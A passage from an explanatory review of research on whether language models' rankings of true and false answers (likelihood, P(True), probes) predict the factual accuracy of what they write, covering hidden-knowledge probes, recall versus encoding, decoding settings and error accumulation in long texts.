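Qian and colleagues propose choosing a setup whose scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above guessing and keep models in a stable order from one checkpoint to the next. By these criteria, scoring full answers worked better for small models, while lettered questions became more competitive for larger ones. None of the criteria involves checking a model's written claims against the facts, so a setup can meet all three and still rank models differently than they would rank on the accuracy of what they write.

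## Facts that a model recognises but does not write

Evaluators can measure in several ways whether a model prefers one answer to another, such as "Paris" to "Lyon" as the capital of France. They can compare the likelihoods the model assigns to the two answers after the question, as in a ranking test. They can also show the model the question with one proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and measure the probability that the model says "True". Kadavath and colleagues proposed this measure, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). If evaluators have access to the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text, they can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether an answer is correct.

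Only the likelihood directly measures how often a model writes an answer, because sampling produces each answer in proportion to its likelihood. P(True) is the probability of a different text after a different prompt, so it can be high for an answer the model would almost never write. A probe's output isn't the probability of any text. A model can therefore rank true statements above false ones by P(True) or by a probe and still write something false.

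The measures can favour different answers, even among those the model has just written. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM-2 Large write four answers to each TruthfulQA question, then used different scores to pick one. The chosen answer was truthful for 48.2% of questions with raw likelihood, 52.8% with the length-normalised score and 59.1% with a version of P(True). With GPT-3, P(True) beat likelihood by less than one percentage point. TruthfulQA favours P(True) because the misconceptions it tests tend to be likely answers.

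### A score for every pair of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared all three kinds of measure on the same answers. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and computed

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

K is a score's pairwise ranking accuracy on a single question, with ties counted as misses. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it is based on token probabilities, as likelihood and P(True) are, and internal if it is based on the model's internal states, as a probe's output is. If an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

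The study tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The roughly 1,700 test questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These answers are hard to guess, and each question has only one right answer, though it may be worded in several ways.

Each model gave one answer to each question by greedy decoding and 1,000 by sampling. Using the model's own answers as candidates makes the test harder, because they include the mistakes the model is most likely to make. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer if the samples didn't include it, which happened for 64% of questions.

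Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from another family, judged which answers were correct. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of its judgements by hand and estimated that it recognised nearly all correct answers. Looking only for the exact reference wording would have missed 60% to 80% of the correct answers.

### The Volvo B58

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores for six answers were as follows.

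| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

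Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By likelihood, "Volvo" scores higher than every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" and scores higher than the other three incorrect answers. "Volvo" scores higher than only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

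Gemma's answer depends only on the likelihood column. When it gives one of these six answers, it is correct less than 2% of the time. Even the likelihood-based K of 37.5% is a poor guide to how often Gemma answers correctly, because K gives "BMW" and "Stellantis" equal weight.

The probe can also have a perfect K without giving any answer a high probability. It gives "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct, so a cut-off of 50% would reject all six answers. "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group", at 0.080 against 0.065.

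### Correct answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

The probe had the highest average K for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, as 0.70 is to 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral if the overall figure is a simple average.

The 40% is the gap between the probe and P(True), which was always the best external score. The gap between the probe and the likelihoods is larger. Llama's gap is small because its P(True) scores are good, but its likelihoods are much further behind the probe. The difference between P(True) and likelihood means that a model can often pick out the correct answer when asked about it directly, although it is unlikely to write that answer. This difference matters at least as much for predicting what a model writes as the one between P(True) and the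 probe.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 samples. An answer with a likelihood of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so most of these answers must be rarer than that. For some of these questions, the model could have written the right answer in other words, so Gekhman and colleagues also counted only questions for which no sampled answer was correct in any wording and the reference answer had a likelihood below 1%. That left 7.2%. The Volvo question isn't among them, because Gemma sometimes wrote "Volvo".

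Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each way of choosing an answer gave a correct one, averaged over the three models.

| Answer chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 13.3% |
| The greedy answer | 21.2% |
| The majority answer among 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| The likeliest of 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| The sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
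| A correct answer whenever any sample is correct | 44.3% |

A random sample does worse than the greedy answer because sampling often picks one of the many unlikely answers. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer because it chooses one token at a time, but searching 1,000 samples for a more likely answer gains only 1.1 points. Most of the errors therefore come from the likelihoods the model assigns rather than from greedy decoding missing the most likely answer.

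Using the probe to choose among the samples adds another 1.4 points. The larger gain, to 32.0%, requires someone to supply the correct answer first, so it measures what the models fail to write but can't be achieved in practice.

The probe also makes many mistakes of the opposite kind. At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of questions, but the probe ranked a correct sample first for only 23.7%. So for about 21% of questions, the model wrote a correct answer at least once and the probe ranked a wrong one above it. That is more than twice the 9% of questions for which the probe ranked first an answer the model never wrote. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the correct samples were lucky guesses, which is plausible with 1,000 attempts.

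### Does the probe add knowledge of its own?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might supply knowledge that the model lacks. If its training examples included who was married to whom, its score would be little evidence of what the model knows.

Gekhman and colleagues designed the training so that the probe wouldn't learn the test answers from it. They used 2,000 training questions that didn't overlap with the test. For marriages, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, since "A is married to B" also reveals B's spouse. The probe is linear, so it only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. Halving the training set hardly changed the probe's performance, which should have dropped if the probe worked by memorising facts.

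Gekhman and colleagues also chose the examples so that the probe would learn to compare answers to the same question. A probe trained on a mixture of questions could score well just by detecting how certain the model is, without any information about which answer is right. So they mostly used questions that the model could answer, with the correct greedy answer as the positive example and a wrong answer sampled from the same model as the negative one. K then measures the probe's performance within each question, where detecting general certainty doesn't help. They explain why other ways of choosing the examples might mislead a probe, but they didn't test whether they would.

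This is a good answer to the worry that the probe memorised the facts, but it is less convincing against the weaker objection that the probe learned what a plausible answer looks like. Internal states contain much information about names, such as the language they come from. If the probe had learned to give Swedish-sounding names a higher rank when asked for a Swedish singer's spouse, it could rank the right name high even if the model had not stored the marriage. Researchers could test for this by adding to the candidates the correct answer to a different question of the same kind and measuring how often the probe ranks it first.

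The comparison with P(True) is also uneven, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled examples and P(True) on none. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if the internal score beats every possible external score, but the study tested only three. A better prompt or some training on the same examples might raise P(True) and shrink the gap. The accuracy of the models' written answers was low whether or not the probe read stored facts.

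### The same fact with and without its context

Another explanation is that models can write many of these facts, but only in the right context. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by comparing what models write in different settings, without looking at internal states. Three of the researchers had also worked on *Inside-Out*. The team wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave the questions to 13 models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.

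One fact is that bassist Bobby Paterson founded the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The ten questions fall into three groups.

- **Encoding.** The model receives the Wikipedia text up to "along with bassist" and continues it. In another version, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. The text is there to recreate the conditions in which the model probably learned the fact.
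- **Recall.** The model answers four questions without the text. Two ask for the bassist, in different wordings, and two ask for the band, given the bassist.
- **Recognition.** The model answers the same four questions with four lettered options.

Each model answered every question eight times. It passed a question if more than half of its answers were correct, leaving out the few that the grader couldn't clearly mark as correct or incorrect. This share of correct answers is the factual accuracy of generation, T/(T+F), for a single question. Calderon and colleagues call a fact encoded if the model passes either encoding question, and known if it passes all four recall questions. They also tested recall with "thinking", where the model writes intermediate text before its answer.

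| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models they tested have stored 95% to 98% of the facts but cannot recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking. (Their detailed results give 26% to 34%.) On this view, recall is now a bigger problem than storage.

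The definitions explain part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the Wikipedia text, and the results are independent. It would encode 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts and know 0.9⁴, or 66%, even though the context made no difference.

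The same arithmetic affects their finding on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to recall. In the invented example, lowering the pass rate from 90% to 80% would reduce encoding from 99% to 96%, but recall from 66% to 41%. Real results aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller. Comparing pass rates on single questions with and without the text would show how much of the gap comes from context.

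The effect of thinking is further evidence that models store facts they don't readily write. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled, and at most about 20% of those that weren't encoded. These models also gave correct answers more consistently when thinking, so they weren't just producing more varied guesses. The facts take only one step to state, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. But facts that had passed an encoding question were also more likely to be close to passing the recall questions without thinking.

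The knowledge that looked hidden in *Inside-Out* may instead depend on context, in which case the right prompt would bring it out. Running the encoding questions on the 9% of facts that the models never wrote would test this.

If context does matter, a ranking test like FACTOR is limited in what it can predict. FACTOR's prefix is much like the text in an encoding question, so ranking the true sentence first may show that the model can use the fact in an encyclopedia article, but not that it will state the fact when somebody simply asks.

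### Reversed questions

Models often recall a fact less reliably when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. If the source names the band before the bassist, a question asking for the bassist is direct and one asking for the band is reversed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked directly and 74.0% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models recalled more when asked directly. With thinking, GPT-5's gap shrank from nine percentage points to two.

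The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when the models chose from lettered options. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and fail only at retrieving the answer.

This recognition test uses lettered multiple-choice questions instead of comparing likelihoods. Calderon and colleagues couldn't compute likelihoods for most of the commercial models because the companies don't release token probabilities. The options can also help a model in ways unrelated to the fact being tested. In their published example, the question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is "Friends Again", which a model can rule out from the question alone.

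Ranking answers by likelihood might give a different result. A model that rarely writes "Love and Money" in reply to the reverse question must give it a low likelihood there, and may well give another band a higher one. The model could then pass the lettered question but fail the ranking test. For short answers like this, the ranking test would better predict what the model writes.

### Producing an answer and endorsing it

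Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, measured how closely a model's probability of producing an answer tracks its probability of endorsing it. To measure production, they gave the model an unfinished sentence such as "A poodle is a kind of" and looked at the probability p of the first token of "mammal". To measure endorsement, they asked whether it is true that a poodle is a mammal and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They turned both into log-odds:

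$$\text{production} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{endorsement} = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

For example, a p of 0.02 gives a production score of −3.9, and probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" give an endorsement score of 2.2. Rodriguez and colleagues computed the correlation between the two scores across a set of questions and answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the endorsement score rises in a straight line with the production score.

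A model can accept an answer it is unlikely to write, or reject one it is likely to write. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, accepted "mammal" for poodles but was fairly unlikely to produce it. For olives, "fruit" was the most likely continuation, but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The correlation between accepting an answer and producing it was 0.76 on questions about categories like these, and 0.19 on TriviaQA, where the dataset contains only correct answers.

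The low figure on TriviaQA comes from comparing correct answers across different questions, so the model might still rank the right answer above wrong ones within each question by both measures. An answer's first token can also be improbable just because the answer could begin in several ways, which is a form of competition between wordings.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the models to make endorsement follow production. They picked pairs of answers, usually to different questions, where the model was much likelier to produce one than the other. If w is the endorsement prompt for the likelier answer and l the prompt for the less likely one, training minimises

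$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P(\text{Yes} \mid w) - \log P(\text{Yes} \mid l)]\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as "Yes" becomes more probable for w than for l. It doesn't depend on which answer is true. A model that produces a misconception with high probability would learn to endorse it too.

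The correlation rose by 0.318 on average across models and tasks. The TriviaQA results show how production and endorsement each changed. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the correct first token's rank among all possible tokens, so it is 1 if the correct token always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

| Model | Correlation, before → after | Mean reciprocal rank, before → after | Correct answers endorsed, before → after |
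|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.19 → 0.57 | 0.53 → 0.10 | 63.7% → 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.13 → 0.70 | 0.47 → 0.48 | 100% → 5.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.19 → 0.65 | 0.55 → 0.53 | 64.3% → 0.0% |

After training, the instruction-tuned Llama model answered "No" to every correct answer in the test, although its correlation had more than tripled. This can happen because the loss only compares pairs. If "Yes" becomes less probable for all answers but stays more probable for answers the model is likely to produce than for others, the correlation can be high even when the model's verdict on every correct answer is wrong.

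The training also badly damaged Gemma's ability to write correct answers, although it only adjusted the model's answers to yes/no questions. Adding a term that penalised changes from the original model prevented most of this damage, and the mean reciprocal rank was then 0.45.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training production to follow endorsement. If models endorse true answers that they rarely write, this should in principle help them write those answers. On TriviaQA, the correlation between production and endorsement rose in all three models, but the mean reciprocal rank of correct answers fell, to 0.17 in Gemma, 0.20 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.38 in its instruction-tuned version. Ordinary training on correct answers raised the mean reciprocal rank to between 0.58 and 0.64, but in Gemma it left the correlation practically unchanged, at 0.18.

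## How sampling and text length weaken the link

A ranking test measures the model's probabilities after a correct prefix. When the model writes, software picks the tokens, the model continues from its own earlier text, including any mistakes, and the request usually doesn't specify which facts to include. Each of these differences can change how much of a text is true, even if the model stays the same.

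### Picking one name

Suppose a model has written "The film's screenwriter was" and each candidate name is a single token. The model gives the true name a probability of 0.40 and thirty false names 0.02 each. The true name is twenty times as likely as any other, so the model passes the ranking test.

Greedy decoding always writes the true name, while plain sampling writes it 40% of the time. A temperature setting changes these odds. With a temperature of τ, the probability of each name becomes

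$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model gives the true name a probability of 0.4 and each of 30 false names a probability of 0.02. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability before rescaling, which raises the true name's share from 40% to 0.16/(0.16 + 30 × 0.0004), or 93%. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which lowers the share from 40% to 13%.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, then discards the rest. With p at 0.9, the true name and 25 false ones remain, so the probability of sampling the true name is 0.4/0.9, or 44%. With p at 0.5, the true name and only five false ones remain, and the probability is 80%.

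The last column of the table shows a fact for which the model ranks a false name above the true one. The false name has a probability of 0.40, the true name has 0.30, and fifteen other false names have 0.02 each.

| Decoding | Chance of writing the true name when it ranks first | Chance when it ranks second |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 93% | 35% |
| Plain sampling | 40% | 30% |
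| Temperature 2 | 13% | 17% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 80% | 43% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 44% | 33% |

With greedy decoding, the model in this example writes the true name always and only when it ranks that name first. With sampling, it gets some facts wrong that it ranks correctly and some right that it ranks wrongly. If the model ranked half of the facts correctly, it would be right 50% of the time with greedy decoding, 35% with plain sampling, and 64% with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Real models differ in how their probabilities are spread, so the best setting has to be found by testing. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, greedy answers were correct 21.2% of the time and random samples 13.3%.

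### Fewer errors, more repetition

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of decoding on longer texts with FactualityPrompts, a set of 16,000 sentences for models to continue. Half are true, and the other half are false, such as "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol." Software excluded continuations with no facts to check, such as "I like eating apples!"

After true prompts, switching from top-p sampling at 0.9 to greedy decoding lowered the largest model's entity error rate from 33.3% to 20.9% and raised the share of texts that Wikipedia supported from 11.8% to 31.9%. With greedy decoding, even a model with 8.3 billion parameters made fewer entity errors (28.1%) than the largest model did with sampling, so comparing the two under these different settings would make the smaller one look more accurate.

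Greedy decoding can't prevent an error when the model gives a wrong name the highest probability. For example, the largest model wrote that the film *The Best of Me* was based on a novel by Gayle Forman. The novel is by Nicholas Sparks, whose books are similar to Forman's.

Greedy decoding also tends to repeat itself. After a true sentence about a symptom of lung cancer, the largest model wrote that more than 228,000 people in the United States would be diagnosed with the disease that year, then repeated that sentence until the text ended. Such a text makes only one claim, so greedy decoding may have a lower error rate partly because it covers fewer facts.

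Lee and colleagues tried to keep the accuracy of greedy decoding without the repetition. They suspected that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. Almost anything can follow a full stop, but few continuations of "Samuel Witwer's father is" are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers the top-p cut-off as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence, the cut-off is

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

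Here λ sets how fast the cut-off falls and ω is its minimum. The cut-off returns to p at the start of each sentence. With p and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the cut-off is 0.90 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth, and it stays at 0.30 from the twelfth. If the screenwriter's name came ninth or later in the sentence, the cut-off would be below 0.40 and only the true name could be sampled.

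Lee and colleagues tested each part of the method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In the table, diversity is the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations of the same prompt. Greedy decoding produces the same continuation ten times, so its diversity can't be much above 0.1.

| Decoding | Entity errors | Supported texts | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
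| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Falling cut-off only | 41.1% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| With reset at each sentence | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| With reset and minimum of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

The full method reduced entity errors about four-fifths as much as greedy decoding did, with about a fifth as much repetition. But its cut-off depends only on a token's position in the sentence, so it is loose for a date at the start, where a wrong choice makes the sentence false, and strict for a harmless adjective near the end.

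Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *REAL Sampling*, tried to set the cut-off according to whether the model lacks a fact. A model can spread its probability over many tokens because they are all acceptable, or because only one is right and the model hasn't learned which. Entropy, a measure of this spread, is high in both cases. But larger models tend to be more certain in the second case, so their entropy is lower. Chang and colleagues trained a small model to predict how entropy falls with model size and to extrapolate it to an infinitely large model. If e is the predicted entropy of the model that writes the text and z is the extrapolated value, the cut-off is

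$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{e-z}{\kappa}\right)$$

where a higher κ allows more diversity. The entropy of the screenwriter example is 2.71, using natural logarithms. If there is only one right name, z should be close to 0, and with κ at 2 the cut-off is 0.26, so only the true name survives. If all 31 names were acceptable, z would also be about 2.71, the cut-off would be 1, and sampling would keep every name.

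On FactualityPrompts, texts from Pythia 6.9B, an open base model, scored higher for factual accuracy with this method than with top-p sampling at the same diversity. The human ratings are less convincing. For 100 prompts, with two raters each, the new method won on factual accuracy in 26% of comparisons, lost in 20.5% and tied in the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Chang and colleagues also combined it with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which a large model gives a higher probability than a small one does. The combination and contrastive decoding alone both clearly beat top-p sampling. When raters compared these two directly, the combination won 23.5% of the time and lost 23%.

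### Temperature in newer models

Temperature seems to matter less in newer instruction-tuned models, at least when the prompt contains the information they need. In *MemoReason* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was 69.7% accurate at temperature 0 and 69.4% accurate at 0.5 when reasoning about real facts in a supplied text. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models' scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older model, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

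Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases. But when the documents didn't contain the answer, most models made up an answer less often at higher temperatures. Models also got stuck in endless loops up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

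Sampling should have only a small effect when a model is confident in the true answer. If the true name has a probability of 0.98, plain sampling is only two percentage points less accurate than greedy decoding. Models are probably this confident about many answers that they can read in the prompt, so these studies provide little evidence about how sampling affects facts that a model must recall from its training.

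*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) measures how firmly a model holds a fact by finding the "breaking" temperature at which the model loses confidence in its answer. Suppose this happens when the true name's probability falls below one half. With thirty equally likely false names, the breaking temperature is 0.88 if the true name's probability is 0.40 at temperature 1, and 2.14 if it is 0.98. A ranking test would pass both facts, because the true name is more likely than any single false name in each case.

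### Mistakes in the model's own text

An error earlier in the text can change which of two statements a model gives the higher probability. A model can therefore rank a true statement above a false one in a test and still write the false one after making a mistake.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) provoked such mistakes with yes/no questions that models of the time usually couldn't answer in one step. When they asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number, it wrongly answered "No" and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

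Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 500 questions on each of three topics, which were prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. On average, ChatGPT answered 60.1% wrongly and GPT-4 83.4%. Both models began more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No", before any reasoning, and whenever that answer was wrong, they went on to justify it. The researchers then asked each model about the false claims in its own justifications. ChatGPT recognised 67.4% of them as false and GPT-4 87.0%. ChatGPT's rate varied from 36.9% for prime numbers to 96.6% for flights.

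These rates include only false claims, so a general tendency to answer "No" would raise them. Still, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for a model's false claims if the model rejects them when they are presented on their own. Like P(True), this check measures which claims a model endorses, so it doesn't show how a likelihood test would rank them.

Raising the temperature to 0.9 hardly helped, and the error rates were still 58.5% and 81.7%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, so that the model reasoned before answering, reduced them to 9.4% and 3.9%.

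The hard questions might cause both the wrong answers and the false justifications. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided this problem by planting errors. Models kept a running total of numbers from a list in the prompt, and the researchers replaced some of the earlier totals with wrong ones. They counted a new total as correct if the model had updated the previous one correctly, even if the previous one was wrong. Models, including large ones such as DeepSeek-V3, were less accurate at the hundredth step when the researchers planted more errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed equally accurate as errors were added. The task requires no recall of facts, so the results may not apply to writing a biography.

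In biographies, an early error seems to have little effect on the accuracy of later claims. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the first sentence of each GPT-4o biography false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth. They then let GPT-4o continue from both the original and the false version. In the second sentence, 91.5% of claims were supported after the false opening and 92.0% after the original. Across all the text after the first sentence, the figures were 91.2% and 90.8%.

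The type of error probably explains the difference. Someone who denies that 9677 is prime needs a false factorisation to defend the answer, but someone who gets Ford's date of birth wrong can still list his films correctly. The false prompts in FactualityPrompts had a larger effect. With greedy decoding, the largest model's entity error rate was 28.0% after false prompts and 20.9% after true ones.

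### From single claims to whole texts

Suppose 95% of a model's claims are true and each text contains 20 claims. If errors are independent, the chance that a text is entirely true is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If errors are independent, a text of 20 claims has a 36% chance of being entirely true at 95% accuracy per claim, and an 82% chance at 99%. A small difference between two models on single facts can therefore become a large one for readers who need every claim to be right. Sinha and colleagues calculate that the chance of an error-free sequence falls to half after ln 0.5/ln p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. This is about 14 claims at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%. The average share of true claims doesn't depend on length, so at 95% accuracy per claim it stays at 95%.

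When errors are concentrated in fewer texts, more texts are entirely true. At 95% accuracy, a text with 20 claims contains one error on average. If every text contains exactly one error, no text is entirely true, but if all the errors fall in 5% of the texts, the other 95% are entirely true.

For GPT-4o's biographies, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, and almost none between claims further apart. If each claim depends only on the one before it, and neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance of an entirely true text is

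$$0.95\,(0.95+0.05\rho)^{19}$$

The share of texts that are entirely true is 40% for a correlation of 0.1 and 59% for 0.5. But Zhao and colleagues compared claims within the same text, which leaves out the clustering of errors that occurs when a model is much more accurate about some people than others. If its accuracy were 99% for half of the people and 91% for the other half, about 48% of the texts would be entirely true, even if errors within each text were independent.

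### Accuracy early and late in a text

The calculations above also assume that accuracy is the same throughout a text. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this with 3,000 questions on 600 Wikipedia topics. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered each question both on its own and in a request that combined five questions on one topic. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth.

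The later questions may have asked for more obscure details, which could explain some of this fall. Comparing the same questions in both settings avoids this problem, and almost all the models were more accurate when they answered each question separately.

A model's short and long answers were either both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of the facts. If a model got 45% of the short answers and 40% of the long ones right, and the two were unrelated, this would happen for only 51% of the facts. A short answer therefore helps predict whether the model will get a fact right in a longer text, but the prediction is wrong for about a quarter of the facts. A ranking test, in which the model writes nothing, is unlikely to predict this much better.

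Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that right and wrong answers came in runs, which they call momentum. After four right answers, the fifth was right 57% of the time, while after three wrong answers, the next was right 24% of the time. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed ones, so runs would appear even if no answer influenced the next.

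GPT-4o's biographies also became less accurate with length. The supported share fell from 94.5% in texts of about 100 words to 90.5% in texts of about 500. To check whether the amount of preceding text was the cause, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 words on a person's career after a section of varying length on another part of their life. Accuracy in the career section stayed between 92.3% and 92.8%, whether the earlier section had 100 words or more than 400.

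Summaries can become less accurate towards the end even though the source document supplies the facts. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, 2025) divided long summaries into fifths and used software to score how well the source supported each part. For the longest Wikipedia texts, the score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Most models showed a similar decline, but Mistral-7B often scored lowest near the beginning.

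### Which facts come up

Zhao and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's biographies become less accurate as they get longer because the model uses its most reliable facts first and turns to doubtful ones when it has to write more. They compared texts with 400 words on one part of a person's life with texts that had 200 words on each of two parts. The texts with two topics were more accurate by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for example 88.3% against 86.0% for early life and career.

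One of their examples suggests that GPT-4o makes more errors in longer texts for reasons besides running out of facts. Its 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gives February 2010 as the start of his term as Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh. The 200-word version gives 2009, which failed the fact-check. GPT-4o hadn't run out of facts here, since both versions date the same appointment.

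The choice of facts can make writing look either better or worse than a ranking test predicts, because the test gives every fact equal weight. In a text, a fact counts as often as the model mentions it. Suppose there are n facts, claims about fact i are true with probability aᵢ, and a share wᵢ of all claims concerns that fact. If ā is the simple average of the aᵢ, then

$$\text{writing accuracy} = \sum_i w_i a_i = \bar{a} + \sum_i \left(w_i - \frac{1}{n}\right)a_i$$

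The last term is positive if the model writes more about the facts it knows well.

Suppose a model writes about ten facts concerning a minor politician. Its claims are true 95% of the time for four familiar facts and 20% of the time for the other six, so the average across the ten facts is 50%. If 90% of the claims in a short biography concern the four familiar facts, its accuracy is 87.5%. If a user then asks for more detail and 90% of the claims in the reply concern the other six, accuracy falls to 27.5%. A ranking test on the ten facts would give the same score in both cases.

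A model may still write about the facts it ranks wrongly. In the FACTOR experiment, GPT-J wrote about those facts more often than the ones it ranked correctly.

Models can also make claims when no true answer is available. Roig included questions about people and details that the documents didn't contain, so any specific answer was invented. With documents of about 32,000 tokens and a temperature of 0, GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3-235B had fairly similar overall accuracy on the same hardware (92.2% and 89.3%). But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 5.7% of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen3-235B did so for 22.8%. A ranking test can't detect this difference because each of its items contains a true statement.

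## What happens to the writing when training or steering changes the ranking

Researchers can test whether better ranking makes writing truer by changing how a model ranks texts and checking whether its writing changes too. They have done this by training models on pairs of texts, altering a model's internal states as it runs, and changing how software turns those states into probabilities.

### How training on pairs changes likelihoods

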